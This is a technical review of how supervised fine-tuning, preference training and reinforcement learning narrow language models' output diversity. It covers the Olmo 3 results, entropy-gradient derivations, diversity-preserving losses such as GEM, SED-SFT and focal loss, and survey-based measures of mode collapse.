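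Preference training does not always narrow the distribution either. On the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's semantic diversity from 0.105 to 0.141, though reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. DPO also raised Think's diversity on two sets of math problems and one of coding problems, but by 0.007 or less, which may be noise. A preference pair can widen a distribution if the rejected response is one the model gives too often, since lowering its probability leaves more for the others.

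RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. The RL-Zero models had also changed little in other ways, so this does not show that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. They answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Despite the high average, three of the six variants lost between 44% and 51% of their diversity on the open-ended instructions of the Alpaca dataset.

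Both full paths ended at about a third of the base model's diversity, despite their different data. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. The variety of word sequences was stable or rose on many tasks, so the finished models expressed much the same content in different words. In story writing, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

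### Breadth of data and the number of teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss of diversity in Think to its two teachers. SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and two related teachers cover only a narrow range of answers. The Instruct data came from more sources, so the model had a wider range of answers to imitate.

The properties of entropy support part of this account. If two teachers supply equal shares of the examples for a prompt, the model minimizes cross-entropy loss by reproducing the average of their two distributions. The entropy of that average exceeds the teachers' mean entropy by at most log 2, so a second teacher can at most double the effective number of answers, and it adds nothing if both teachers have the same distribution. Three teachers can at most triple the number. How widely each teacher spreads its answers and how much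 the teachers differ should matter more than how many teachers there are.

The Olmo comparison cannot isolate the teachers, since the Instruct data also dropped the reasoning traces and added other kinds of task. To check whether the reasoning format caused the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. They report that diversity did not recover. Their figures for individual tasks support this everywhere except in summarization:

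| Average share of base diversity after SFT | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three summarization tasks | 32% | 72% | 73% |
| Twelve other tasks | 39% | 39% | 60% |

On the twelve other tasks, suppressing the reasoning made no difference, so the gap between Think and Instruct must come from the weights. In summarization, suppressing it closed the gap entirely. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may be bad summaries, but the broader data still cannot explain Instruct's advantage there.

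Experiments that deliberately vary the sources are better evidence. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can preserve the breadth of the output distribution and the diversity of the text. This supports the account for SFT but doesn't settle whether the benefit survives later stages. In Olmo 3, DPO erased most of it. More encouragingly, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on more varied worked solutions generalized better after the same reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on less varied ones.

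### How much of the loss is the removal of wrong answers?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones. If fine-tuning reduced diversity only by removing errors, the correct answers would be as diverse as before.

The share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. It was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test. However, an embedding model built for ordinary prose may miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead, Think's correct HumanEval solutions were fairly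 similar to one another.

Such a check isn't possible for stories or contested questions, which have no single correct answer. Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects. In story writing, Think and Instruct each lost 63%, but a language model judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that diversity fell during SFT even on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The share of problems that the models solved on one attempt rose, but the share solved at least once in several attempts fell rapidly and did not recover with reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 models show no such loss on GSM8K, where all of them solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

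### A study that found no further collapse from alignment

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that alignment training is not what makes AI prose formulaic. The study covers 17 models and counts 24 stylistic features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". For each feature, it divides the frequency in a model's output by the frequency in human-written text, so a ratio of 1 is a match. Most features were far from 1 in base and aligned models alike. Mahapatra tested the effect of alignment on four pairs of models and found no statistically significant difference in any of them:

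| Pair | Mean ratio, base model | Mean ratio, instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

This is weak evidence that alignment has no effect. The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test over 24 features that differ so widely can easily miss a real change. The pairs also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT, and only the two Llama models had RLHF.

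The result also does not contradict Kirk and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The frequency of headers shows how far a model's style departs from human writing on average, but not whether sixteen answers to one question resemble one another. A model could put a header on every answer and still vary the content.

Mahapatra also trained four small models from scratch, adding a reward for high entropy to the loss in three of them. With the strongest reward, a measure of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80, but perplexity rose from 48 to 787, which is 2.8 nats more surprise per token. The distributions therefore became flatter mainly because the model fit real text much worse. Mahapatra considers the strongest reward the best setting overall because the average feature ratio was fairly close to 1, but an average can be close to 1 even when some features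 are much too common and others much too rare.

### Why maximizing reward concentrates probability

SFT and reinforcement learning have different ideal outcomes. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and a reward model scores one at 1.0 and the other at 0.9. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward,

J(q) = Σ_y q(y) r(y)

where q(y) is the model's probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward. An even split earns 0.95, and always giving the first answer earns 1.0, so the optimum drops the second answer entirely. Now suppose instead that the two answers are equally common in a set of SFT examples. Cross-entropy is lowest at an even split, where it is 0.69 nats. A model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 2.31 nats. Expected reward carries no such penalty for abandoning a good answer.

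Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting checkpoint. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes a pressure that comes from the reward objective itself. With a penalty of strength β and a starting distribution q_0, the optimum is

q(y) ∝ q_0(y) exp( r(y) / β )

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because no answer's probability can reach zero. That guarantee is weak in practice. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05. With that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or 7.4, so two answers that were equally likely would end up at 88% and 12%. With a difference of 0.5, the lower-reward answer would almost never appear.

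Reinforcement learning with a correct-or-incorrect reward narrows the range of correct answers, although the formula implies that it should only remove wrong ones. The formula leaves the ratio of two answers' probabilities unchanged if they earn the same reward. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the narrowing occurs because training can only reward the answers it samples.

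Suppose a model gives correct solution A with probability 0.4, correct solution B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Eight samples will miss A 2% of the time and B 43% of the time. Suppose also that training multiplies the weight of each rewarded solution by ten, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the samples include both solutions, A rises to 0.73 and B to 0.18, which keeps their ratio at four to one. If the samples include only A, it rises to 0.87 and B falls to 0.02, even though B is just as correct.

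The second cause Gai and colleagues identify is that correct answers gain probability in proportion to what they already had. This widens the absolute gap between A and B but leaves their shares of the correct answers unchanged, so any narrowing among correct answers in their model must come from the sampling effect. They find that the distribution over wrong answers flattens, because training penalizes the most common errors most.

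### When reinforcement learning lowers token entropy

The same question arises at the level of single tokens. As already described, a small increase in one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability exceeds exp(−H), and raises it otherwise. Real updates change all the logits at once. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* extends the rule to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. For a sampled token k, the change in entropy is approximately

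ΔH ≈ −α (S_k − Σ_i p_i S_i), with S_k = p_k (H + log p_k)

where α is positive for an above-average response and negative for a below-average one. The sum is the average score S of a token drawn from the model.

In the four-token example, S is 0.18 for "all", 0.03 for "the" and about −0.10 for both "your" and "that", and the average is 0.07. Rewarding "all" therefore sharpens the distribution. Rewarding "the" also takes probability from "all", so it flattens the distribution slightly, although the simpler rule predicts sharpening.

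If rewards were unrelated to the tokens' probabilities, these changes would cancel on average. The model samples "all" more often than "that", but the baseline in the formula compensates, so sampling likely tokens more often is not enough to sharpen a distribution. Entropy falls when high-scoring tokens, which are mostly the likely ones, also tend to earn above-average rewards. This should happen in a model that is already good at a task, since its most likely answers are usually right. If a model is confidently wrong, its distribution should become flatter at first.

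*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* tests the simpler rule by training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with some of the updates removed. In correct responses, keeping only the tokens with positive S lowered entropy, and keeping only those with negative S raised it. In incorrect responses, the effects reversed. *UloRL* (2025) reports a similar result in three models. Entropy declined under ordinary training but increased when updates on correct responses skipped the tokens that the model already predicted with high probability.

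*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim) traces the decline in diversity to premature overconfidence at a small number of decision points in a response.

Limiting the loss of entropy can also improve accuracy. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, excluding the tokens with the most extreme effects on entropy raised the share of 500 held-out problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.8% to 80.2%, and average accuracy from 48.0% to 49.7%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 50% to 57%, a difference of only two problems.

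The formula for ΔH also covers SFT, because a cross-entropy step on an observed token changes the logits in the same direction as a GRPO step on a rewarded one. In SFT, however, the tokens come from the data, and every one counts as a success. The average change in entropy is then proportional to the average S of the model's own tokens minus the average S of the tokens in the data. If the data contain more of the model's unlikely tokens than the model would produce, SFT flattens the distribution, which is consistent with what the broader Instruct data did to the narrowed Think model. This dependence on the data is also the basis for Skobelev and colleagues' claim that SFT has no inherent bias towards mode collapse.

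Once the model's distribution matches the data, SFT steps cancel on average. GRPO instead stops changing the model when all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, however similar those responses have become.

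## Why training on one answer per prompt can sharpen a model

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's output distribution matches its training data, whether the data are narrow or broad. This helps explain how supervised fine-tuning could both reduce and restore diversity in Olmo 3. If the data pair each prompt with a single answer and training repeats the pairing many times, the model that fits the data best always gives that answer.

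### The gradient of cross-entropy

The loss on an observed token y is −log p(y). Writing p(y) as a softmax of the logits gives

L = −z_y + log Σ_w exp(z_w)

To see how training changes the logit of some token k, differentiate with respect to z_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the observed token and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_w exp(z_w), which is p(k). The gradient is therefore

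∂L/∂z_k = p(k) − 1 if k = y, and p(k) otherwise

The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that token minus the hard target, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the observed token's logit rises by 1 − p(y), times the learning rate, and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability. These decreases add up to the increase. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe this as a transfer from every other token to the observed one. If the training text is "I like coffee", the update lowers the logit for "tea", even though "tea" would have been just as sensible.

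Suppose the training example continues "So long and thanks for" with "your", which starts at a probability of 0.15. With a learning rate of 1, and treating the logits as if training could adjust them directly, the first step adds 0.85 to the logit of "your" and subtracts 0.44 from "all", 0.33 from "the" and 0.08 from "that". Repeating the same example gives these probabilities:

| Steps | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
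|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Entropy rises at first, because "your" was unlikely, and then falls. After 100 steps the probability of "your" is about 0.99. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 1 but never reach zero, so further training would keep raising it. In a real network, the same weights determine the logits in every context, so training on other examples would also change these logits, and the numbers would differ.

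### One answer or ten

Xie and colleagues give the gradient for any target distribution Q as p(k) − Q(k). When a prompt occurs with several answers, the average target for each answer is how often it occurs.

This example treats each whole answer as a single option and uses a prompt that occurs ten times. If the answer is the same every time, Q gives it a probability of 1, and training drives the model toward zero entropy. If the ten answers are all different, Q gives each a probability of 0.1. A model that already has these probabilities doesn't change on average, because each answer's logit rises by 0.9 on its own example and falls by 0.1 on each of the other nine. Its entropy stays at log 10, or 2.30 nats. If the model instead starts with 0.91 on one answer and 0.01 on each of the others, the same loss flattens the distribution, initially lowering that answer's logit by an average of 0.81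 per example and raising each of the others by 0.09.

Now suppose all ten answers are equally good but the dataset contains only one. A model that learns to give that answer a probability of 0.99, and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, has a training loss of 0.01 nats. On fresh answers drawn evenly from the ten, its loss is 6.1 nats, compared with 2.3 for a model that gives all ten equal probability. This is overfitting, because the model's fit to the training data improves while its fit to the distribution the data came from gets worse.

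Training on one answer per prompt does not by itself sharpen a model. Almost every long context in pretraining data also occurs only once. If a thousand differently worded prompts ask for a city and the responses name many cities, the model can learn to spread its probability across them, since each response is a fresh sample. But on later passes through the data, the model sees the same prompts with the same answers and can memorize each pair. Li and colleagues similarly argue that cross-entropy suits pretraining, where data are plentiful, better than SFT. Sharpening can also occur without overfitting if the responses come from a narrow source, as may have happened with Olmo 3's Think model, which had two teachers.

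### A test with board games

Researchers can use games to check whether a model has dropped good options, because a program can find every best move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B checkpoint on tic-tac-toe and three variants: a 15-cell board, the corners of two joined cubes, and a 5-by-5 board where four cells forming a square win. A solver labelled the best moves exactly in three of the games and used a limited search on the largest board.

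For each game, Sha and colleagues built a single-move dataset and an all-moves dataset from the same positions. If a position had three best moves, both datasets included it three times, but the all-moves dataset used each move once while the single-move dataset repeated one of them. This closely matches the contrast between one answer per prompt and ten, with the number of examples held constant. Each dataset also had a version with a written analysis before the move. Training lasted 18 epochs (passes through the data), except for the largest board, where it lasted 12.

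The researchers then tested the models on 100 training positions and 100 new ones per game, sampling eight moves for each. Single-move training raised accuracy, especially on the training positions, but sharply reduced move entropy. With written reasoning, entropy was close to zero even though many positions had several equally good moves. All-moves training with reasoning reached similar accuracy on the training positions and kept much more entropy. Without reasoning, the all-moves models often remained less accurate.

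### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

A player who stops making bad moves necessarily becomes less varied. To allow for this, Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy, which they call the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling. Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are best, and the model chooses a best move with probability a. Entropy is highest when the model chooses evenly among the best moves and evenly among the rest:

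H_max = h(a) + a log₂ k + (1 − a) log₂(n − k)

Here h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the entropy, in bits, of the choice between a best move and a worse one.

In a position with six legal moves, two of them best, random play has an accuracy of one third and an entropy of 2.58 bits. At 90% accuracy, the highest possible entropy is 1.57 bits. A model that plays the same best move 90% of the time and the same bad move the other 10% has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Of the 2.12 bits lost relative to random play, 1.02 were necessary to reach 90% accuracy, and the other 1.10 are excess narrowing.

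Sha and colleagues plotted accuracy and entropy at the starting checkpoint and at four points during training. In most runs, entropy dropped steeply within the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose. Single-move models were often nearly deterministic long before they became accurate, which put them well below the ceiling. All-moves models stayed closer to the ceiling throughout.

The distance to the ceiling overstates the excess in two ways. First, the ceiling depends on average accuracy. In the six-move example, a model that is always right on half the positions and always wrong on the other half can average at most 1.5 bits, but the ceiling for 50% accuracy is 2.5. Such a model would appear too narrow even if it chose evenly among equally good moves. Second, entropy estimated from eight samples is too low on average. An even choice among four moves has 2 bits of entropy, but estimates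 from eight draws average about 1.7. Neither problem can explain near-zero entropy where several moves are equally good, or the large gap between single-move and all-moves models of similar accuracy.

The experiment is better evidence about narrow data than about overfitting. The single-move dataset always used the first best move the solver listed, so a model could learn that rule and apply it to new positions without memorizing anything. Choosing one of the best moves at random for each position would separate the two explanations. If entropy then collapsed on the training positions but not on new ones, memorization would be the cause.

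Raising the temperature recovered little of the lost variety. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 in the starting checkpoint but by only 0.09 after single-move training. Large gaps between logits would produce this result. If one move has a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the first only to 0.995.

Some narrowing occurred without training. Switching from direct answers to written reasoning lowered the entropy of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, including those with the starting checkpoint, but substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Optimizing the prompt also reduced variety. Against a simple rule-based opponent, the starting checkpoint played 96 different games out of 200 with the original prompt and 6 with the optimized one.

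### Adding an entropy bonus

All-moves data require someone to find the other good answers, which is rarely practical for essays or proofs. Several groups have therefore tried to preserve diversity by changing the loss. The simplest change is to subtract a multiple of the entropy:

L = −log p(y) − γ H(p)

Li and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with γ = 0.1, and the responses contained broken words and fragments of other languages. They attribute these errors to the gradient of the entropy, which becomes infinite as a token's probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reply that the gradient becomes infinite only with respect to the probabilities, and that it shrinks to zero with respect to the logits, which are what the network outputs.

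The reply is correct, but the entropy bonus still gives probability to senseless tokens. For an unobserved token with probability p, cross-entropy lowers the logit by p, and the bonus changes it by γp(−log p − H). Both amounts shrink with p, but the bonus is larger whenever −log p exceeds H + 1/γ. Every token therefore ends up with a small minimum probability. With 128,000 tokens, γ = 0.1 and one endlessly repeated answer, these minimums add up to about 23% of the total probability, spread evenly over sensible and senseless tokens.

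A plain entropy bonus can raise entropy without adding useful answers. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the bonus raised token entropy but did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Limiting the bonus to a fifth of the tokens gave a higher average score (52.3 instead of 50.4).

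### GEM, SED-SFT and tempered focal loss

Li and colleagues' own loss is called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization:

L = −log p(y) + Σ_v p_β(v) log p(v)

where p_β(v) is proportional to p(v)^(1/β), and training treats p_β as a constant. This is the model's distribution at temperature β, so with their setting of β = 0.7 it is a sharpened copy. The gradient is p_β(k) minus the hard target. GEM therefore penalizes the strongest alternatives to the observed token more than cross-entropy does, and the weak ones less. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that its gradient is the same as that of cross-entropy computed at temperature β. Training brings the sharpened copy into line with the data, which leaves the model itself flatter than the data.

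Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, penalize confidence only where there seems to be a real choice:

L = −log p(y) + λ M (p(y) − ½)²

M is 1 if the model's k most probable tokens together have less than a threshold probability, and 0 otherwise. In the best setting, k is 2 and the penalty applies at the 30% of positions where probability is most spread out. This excludes tokens with little room for variation, such as digits that follow from a calculation. The penalty is smallest at a probability of ½, so it also strengthens the training on observed tokens to which the model gives low probability.

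Klypa and Cherednichenko distinguish two ways in which SFT could reduce diversity. A model may ignore rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, or it may forget options it learned in pretraining. They use GEM against forgetting, and against ignoring they use focal loss, which comes from computer vision:

L = −(1 − p(y))^γ log p(y)

The factor in front reduces the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well, leaving more weight for the rest. For a hard target, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

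g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 3, focal loss's multiplier g(p) is 1.29 at a probability of 0.1 but only 0.004 at 0.9. Tempered focal loss (TOFU) combines focal loss with GEM by multiplying GEM's gradient by g(p).

A different loss can also sharpen a model. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p(y), the model's probability for the observed token, so observed tokens with low probability have little effect on training. In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *PriFT* (2026) found that DFT left a large fraction of tokens with almost no entropy.

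The table compares the formulas when only two tokens are possible. It shows how much one example raises the observed token's logit at each current probability of that token, with a learning rate of 1. The last column shows where training would end if the data contained the two tokens in a ratio of 80 to 20.

| Loss | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Result of 80:20 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80:20 |
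| GEM, β = 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 73:27 |
| SED-SFT, where the penalty applies | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 71:29 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.0004 | 59:41 |
| TOFU, γ = 3, β = 0.8 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 59:41 |
| DFT | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 100:0 |

Every value is positive, so none of these losses prevents collapse if training repeats a single answer forever. The diversity-preserving losses slow collapse, and focal loss and TOFU almost stop it once the observed token is likely. But they also make the model's distribution flatter than the data's, even when the data are plentiful and correct. This flattening may help if the dataset is narrower than the range of good answers, but if the 80:20 split was right, only cross-entropy reproduces it.

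### Measured gains and costs

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on a set of instructions with responses from other language models. Average token entropy was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, GEM raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5%, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed. GEM also reduced the average drop in scores on six general tests from 1.5 points to 0.3. However, the loss of diversity that GEM was meant to address was small in their comparison. One measure of variety between responses was 73.6 for the pretrained model given five examples, 71.1 after cross-entropy training and 75.4 after GEM.

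These gains may partly reflect the choice of temperature, since both models generated code at 0.6. If training had fully converged, GEM at 0.6 would match cross-entropy at about 0.86, so a fair test would also try the cross-entropy model at higher temperatures. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that SFT stops well before convergence, so in practice the two may not match exactly.

Chen and colleagues compared the losses on eight mathematics benchmarks, first after SFT and then after the same reinforcement learning. Both starting checkpoints were instruction-tuned. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

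| Loss used in SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after SFT | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 |

SED-SFT lowered accuracy by up to a point at first but raised it by one or two points after reinforcement learning, while DFT's large early lead disappeared. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs varied answers to choose from, but GEM also produced more varied answers than cross-entropy and finished lower on both models. On Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of responses overlaps, the Llama model scored 43.1 with cross-entropy, 38.5 with GEM and 35.6 with SED-SFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that variety at the wrong tokens could explain GEM's result. Their own gain is sensitive to settings,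 though. Of the six combinations they tried on the Llama model, two did worse than cross-entropy, two beat it by less than 0.1 points, and the best one produced the two-point gain.

Klypa and Cherednichenko ran the broadest comparison, covering six general models and three mathematical ones. The results for Mistral-12B, a model that had only been pretrained, are typical. The researchers fine-tuned it for a single epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-generated instructions and responses. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety, and a language model judged quality from 0 to 5:

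| Training | Self-BLEU, stories | Quality | Self-BLEU, short prompts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Training with cross-entropy reduced variety after one pass through the data, so repeated passes aren't needed to cause the loss. Machine-written responses may be less varied than pretraining text, in which case the model was partly matching its data correctly. TOFU restored most of the variety but lowered quality scores by about 0.2 points, and its scores on two tests of factual knowledge stayed close to those from cross-entropy training.

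In mathematics, average accuracy sometimes fell much more. On GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. In these tests, Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the GEM and TOFU models at a temperature of 0.3 because these flatter models gave unstable results at 1.0, the temperature used for the cross-entropy models. A user who wants one reliable solution would be better off with cross-entropy here.

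Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of GEM and focal loss as support for their distinction between forgetting and ignoring. That success is weaker evidence than they suggest, because both losses flatten the distribution regardless of what narrowed it, and flatter distributions usually produce more varied text. A more direct test would track the probabilities of rare answers in the fine-tuning data separately from those of good answers the model learned only in pretraining.

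## Fine-tuning on many human answers: surveys and code

The altered losses are meant to compensate for data that contain too few of the good answers. A more direct remedy is to collect more answers and train on them with ordinary cross-entropy. Opinion surveys are a convenient test because thousands of people have answered the same questions, and the target is the distribution of their answers. The test is also practically useful because some social scientists use language models in place of survey respondents. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compared 15 models with seven real surveys and found limits in how well the models reproduce a population's responses, but also preliminary evidence that training on relevant data helps.

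Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on up to 4.7 million survey answers, and separately on human solutions to programming problems. With enough data, the models' answers became about as varied as people's, whether they had started out too repetitive or too varied.

### Collision probability and the collision ratio

Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a distribution p, this collision probability is

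C(p) = Σ_v p(v)²

Its inverse is the effective number of choices as they define it. To compare a model's distribution q with the target p, they use the collision ratio

R = C(q) / C(p)

A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion. Suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers, and a model gives them probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Two people agree 38% of the time and two draws from the model agree 66.5% of the time, so the ratio R is 1.75. The model has 1.5 effective choices, compared with 2.6 for people.

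### Variance, bias and alignment

Suppose a developer fine-tuned the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample from the target. The resulting probabilities would differ from run to run. Let b(v), the bias, be the average probability that the runs give to answer v, minus its probability under the target. The average collision ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + (1 / C(p)) [ Σ_v Var q(v) + Σ_v b(v)² + 2 Σ_v p(v) b(v) ]

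This follows because the average of a quantity's square equals the quantity's variance plus the square of its average. The average of q(v) is p(v) + b(v), whose square is p(v)² + b(v)² + 2p(v)b(v).

The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only raise R. The last term, the target-bias alignment, can have either sign. The biases add up to zero, since any excess probability on one answer must come from the others. The alignment is negative if the model moves probability from answers that are common in the target to rare ones, and positive if it overweights the common answers relative to how often people give them.

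For example, suppose 80% of people answer "yes" and 20% answer "no", so that C(p) is 0.68. Half of the runs give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. Variance and squared bias each contribute 0.02, but the alignment is −0.12, and the average R is 0.88. If the two halves instead give "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0, the alignment is +0.12 and the average R is 1.24.

Sampling noise alone therefore makes a model repeat itself. A model that simply copies the frequencies in a sample of n answers has no bias, and Skobelev and colleagues show that its expected ratio is

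E[R] = 1 + (N − 1) / n

where N is the target's effective number of choices. With one answer per prompt, R equals N. If N is 3, a sample of 20 answers brings R down to 1.1, but if N is 100, it takes 990. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, because what they learn from one prompt affects their answers to others.

Skobelev and colleagues conclude that SFT has no inherent bias toward mode collapse, but the decomposition supports this only in a narrow sense. It holds for any randomly varying distribution, however it is produced, so it isn't specific to cross-entropy. Two of its three terms can only push toward collapse, and only experiments can show whether the third, the alignment, outweighs them.

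### A bound on the error in diversity

A model that fits the target well can't have badly wrong diversity. The theorem of Skobelev and colleagues makes this precise:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p, q)

The proof treats a match between two draws as an event. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so the gap in collision probability can't exceed the total variation distance between a pair of draws from the target and a pair from the model. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. Because the draws are independent, the divergence for a pair is twice the divergence for one draw, so the bound is √KL(p, q). The same argument works if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

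A KL divergence of 0.04 nats thus allows a gap of at most 0.2. If two people agree 40% of the time, two draws from such a model agree between 20% and 60% of the time, so the model has between 1.7 and 5 effective choices, compared with 2.5 for people. The actual gap is usually well below the limit. In the three-answer example above, the divergence is 0.25 nats, so the limit is 0.5, but the actual gap is 0.285.

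The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1 nat, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Long responses easily exceed 1 nat, since divergence adds up across tokens. For example, an average of 0.01 nats per token gives 2 nats over a 200-token program.

The theorem is also of little use when the target is very varied. If people give 100 equally common answers, C(p) is 0.01, and a divergence of 0.04 nats is compatible with a collision probability of 0.21, or an R of 21. The theorem is therefore informative for short answers with few options, but hardly informative for essays or programs. It also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will reduce the divergence.

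### Synthetic languages

Measuring the three terms of the decomposition requires a known target and many repeated runs, so Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages in which the previous 16 tokens determine the exact probabilities of the next token. For each language, they trained 10,000 small transformers, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes.

In the first language, which has 1,024 tokens, the models started from random weights with nearly flat distributions (R of about 0.24). The alignment was negative at every training-set size from 32,000 to 1 million sequences. It outweighed the other two terms only at the smallest sizes, where the models remained over-dispersed. At most sizes, R was above 1.

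In the second language, which has 50,000 tokens, Skobelev and colleagues first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, which gave a starting R of about 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5. Variation between runs more than accounted for the excess, and the alignment slightly reduced it. With larger fine-tuning sets, the alignment added to the excess only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it explained at most 31% of the excess.

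Small samples can therefore leave a model too repetitive or not repetitive enough compared with the target, but in both languages they mostly left it too repetitive. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the starting distribution, because the two languages also differ in vocabulary and model size.

### Three opinion surveys

The human data came from 473 questions in the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), which both cover the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS), from which 22 countries were used. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a question with lettered options. The training target was the letter that one respondent had chosen. This is a hard target, meaning that all the probability is on one letter, but the same prompt recurs with different letters when respondents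 who share the described characteristics disagree.

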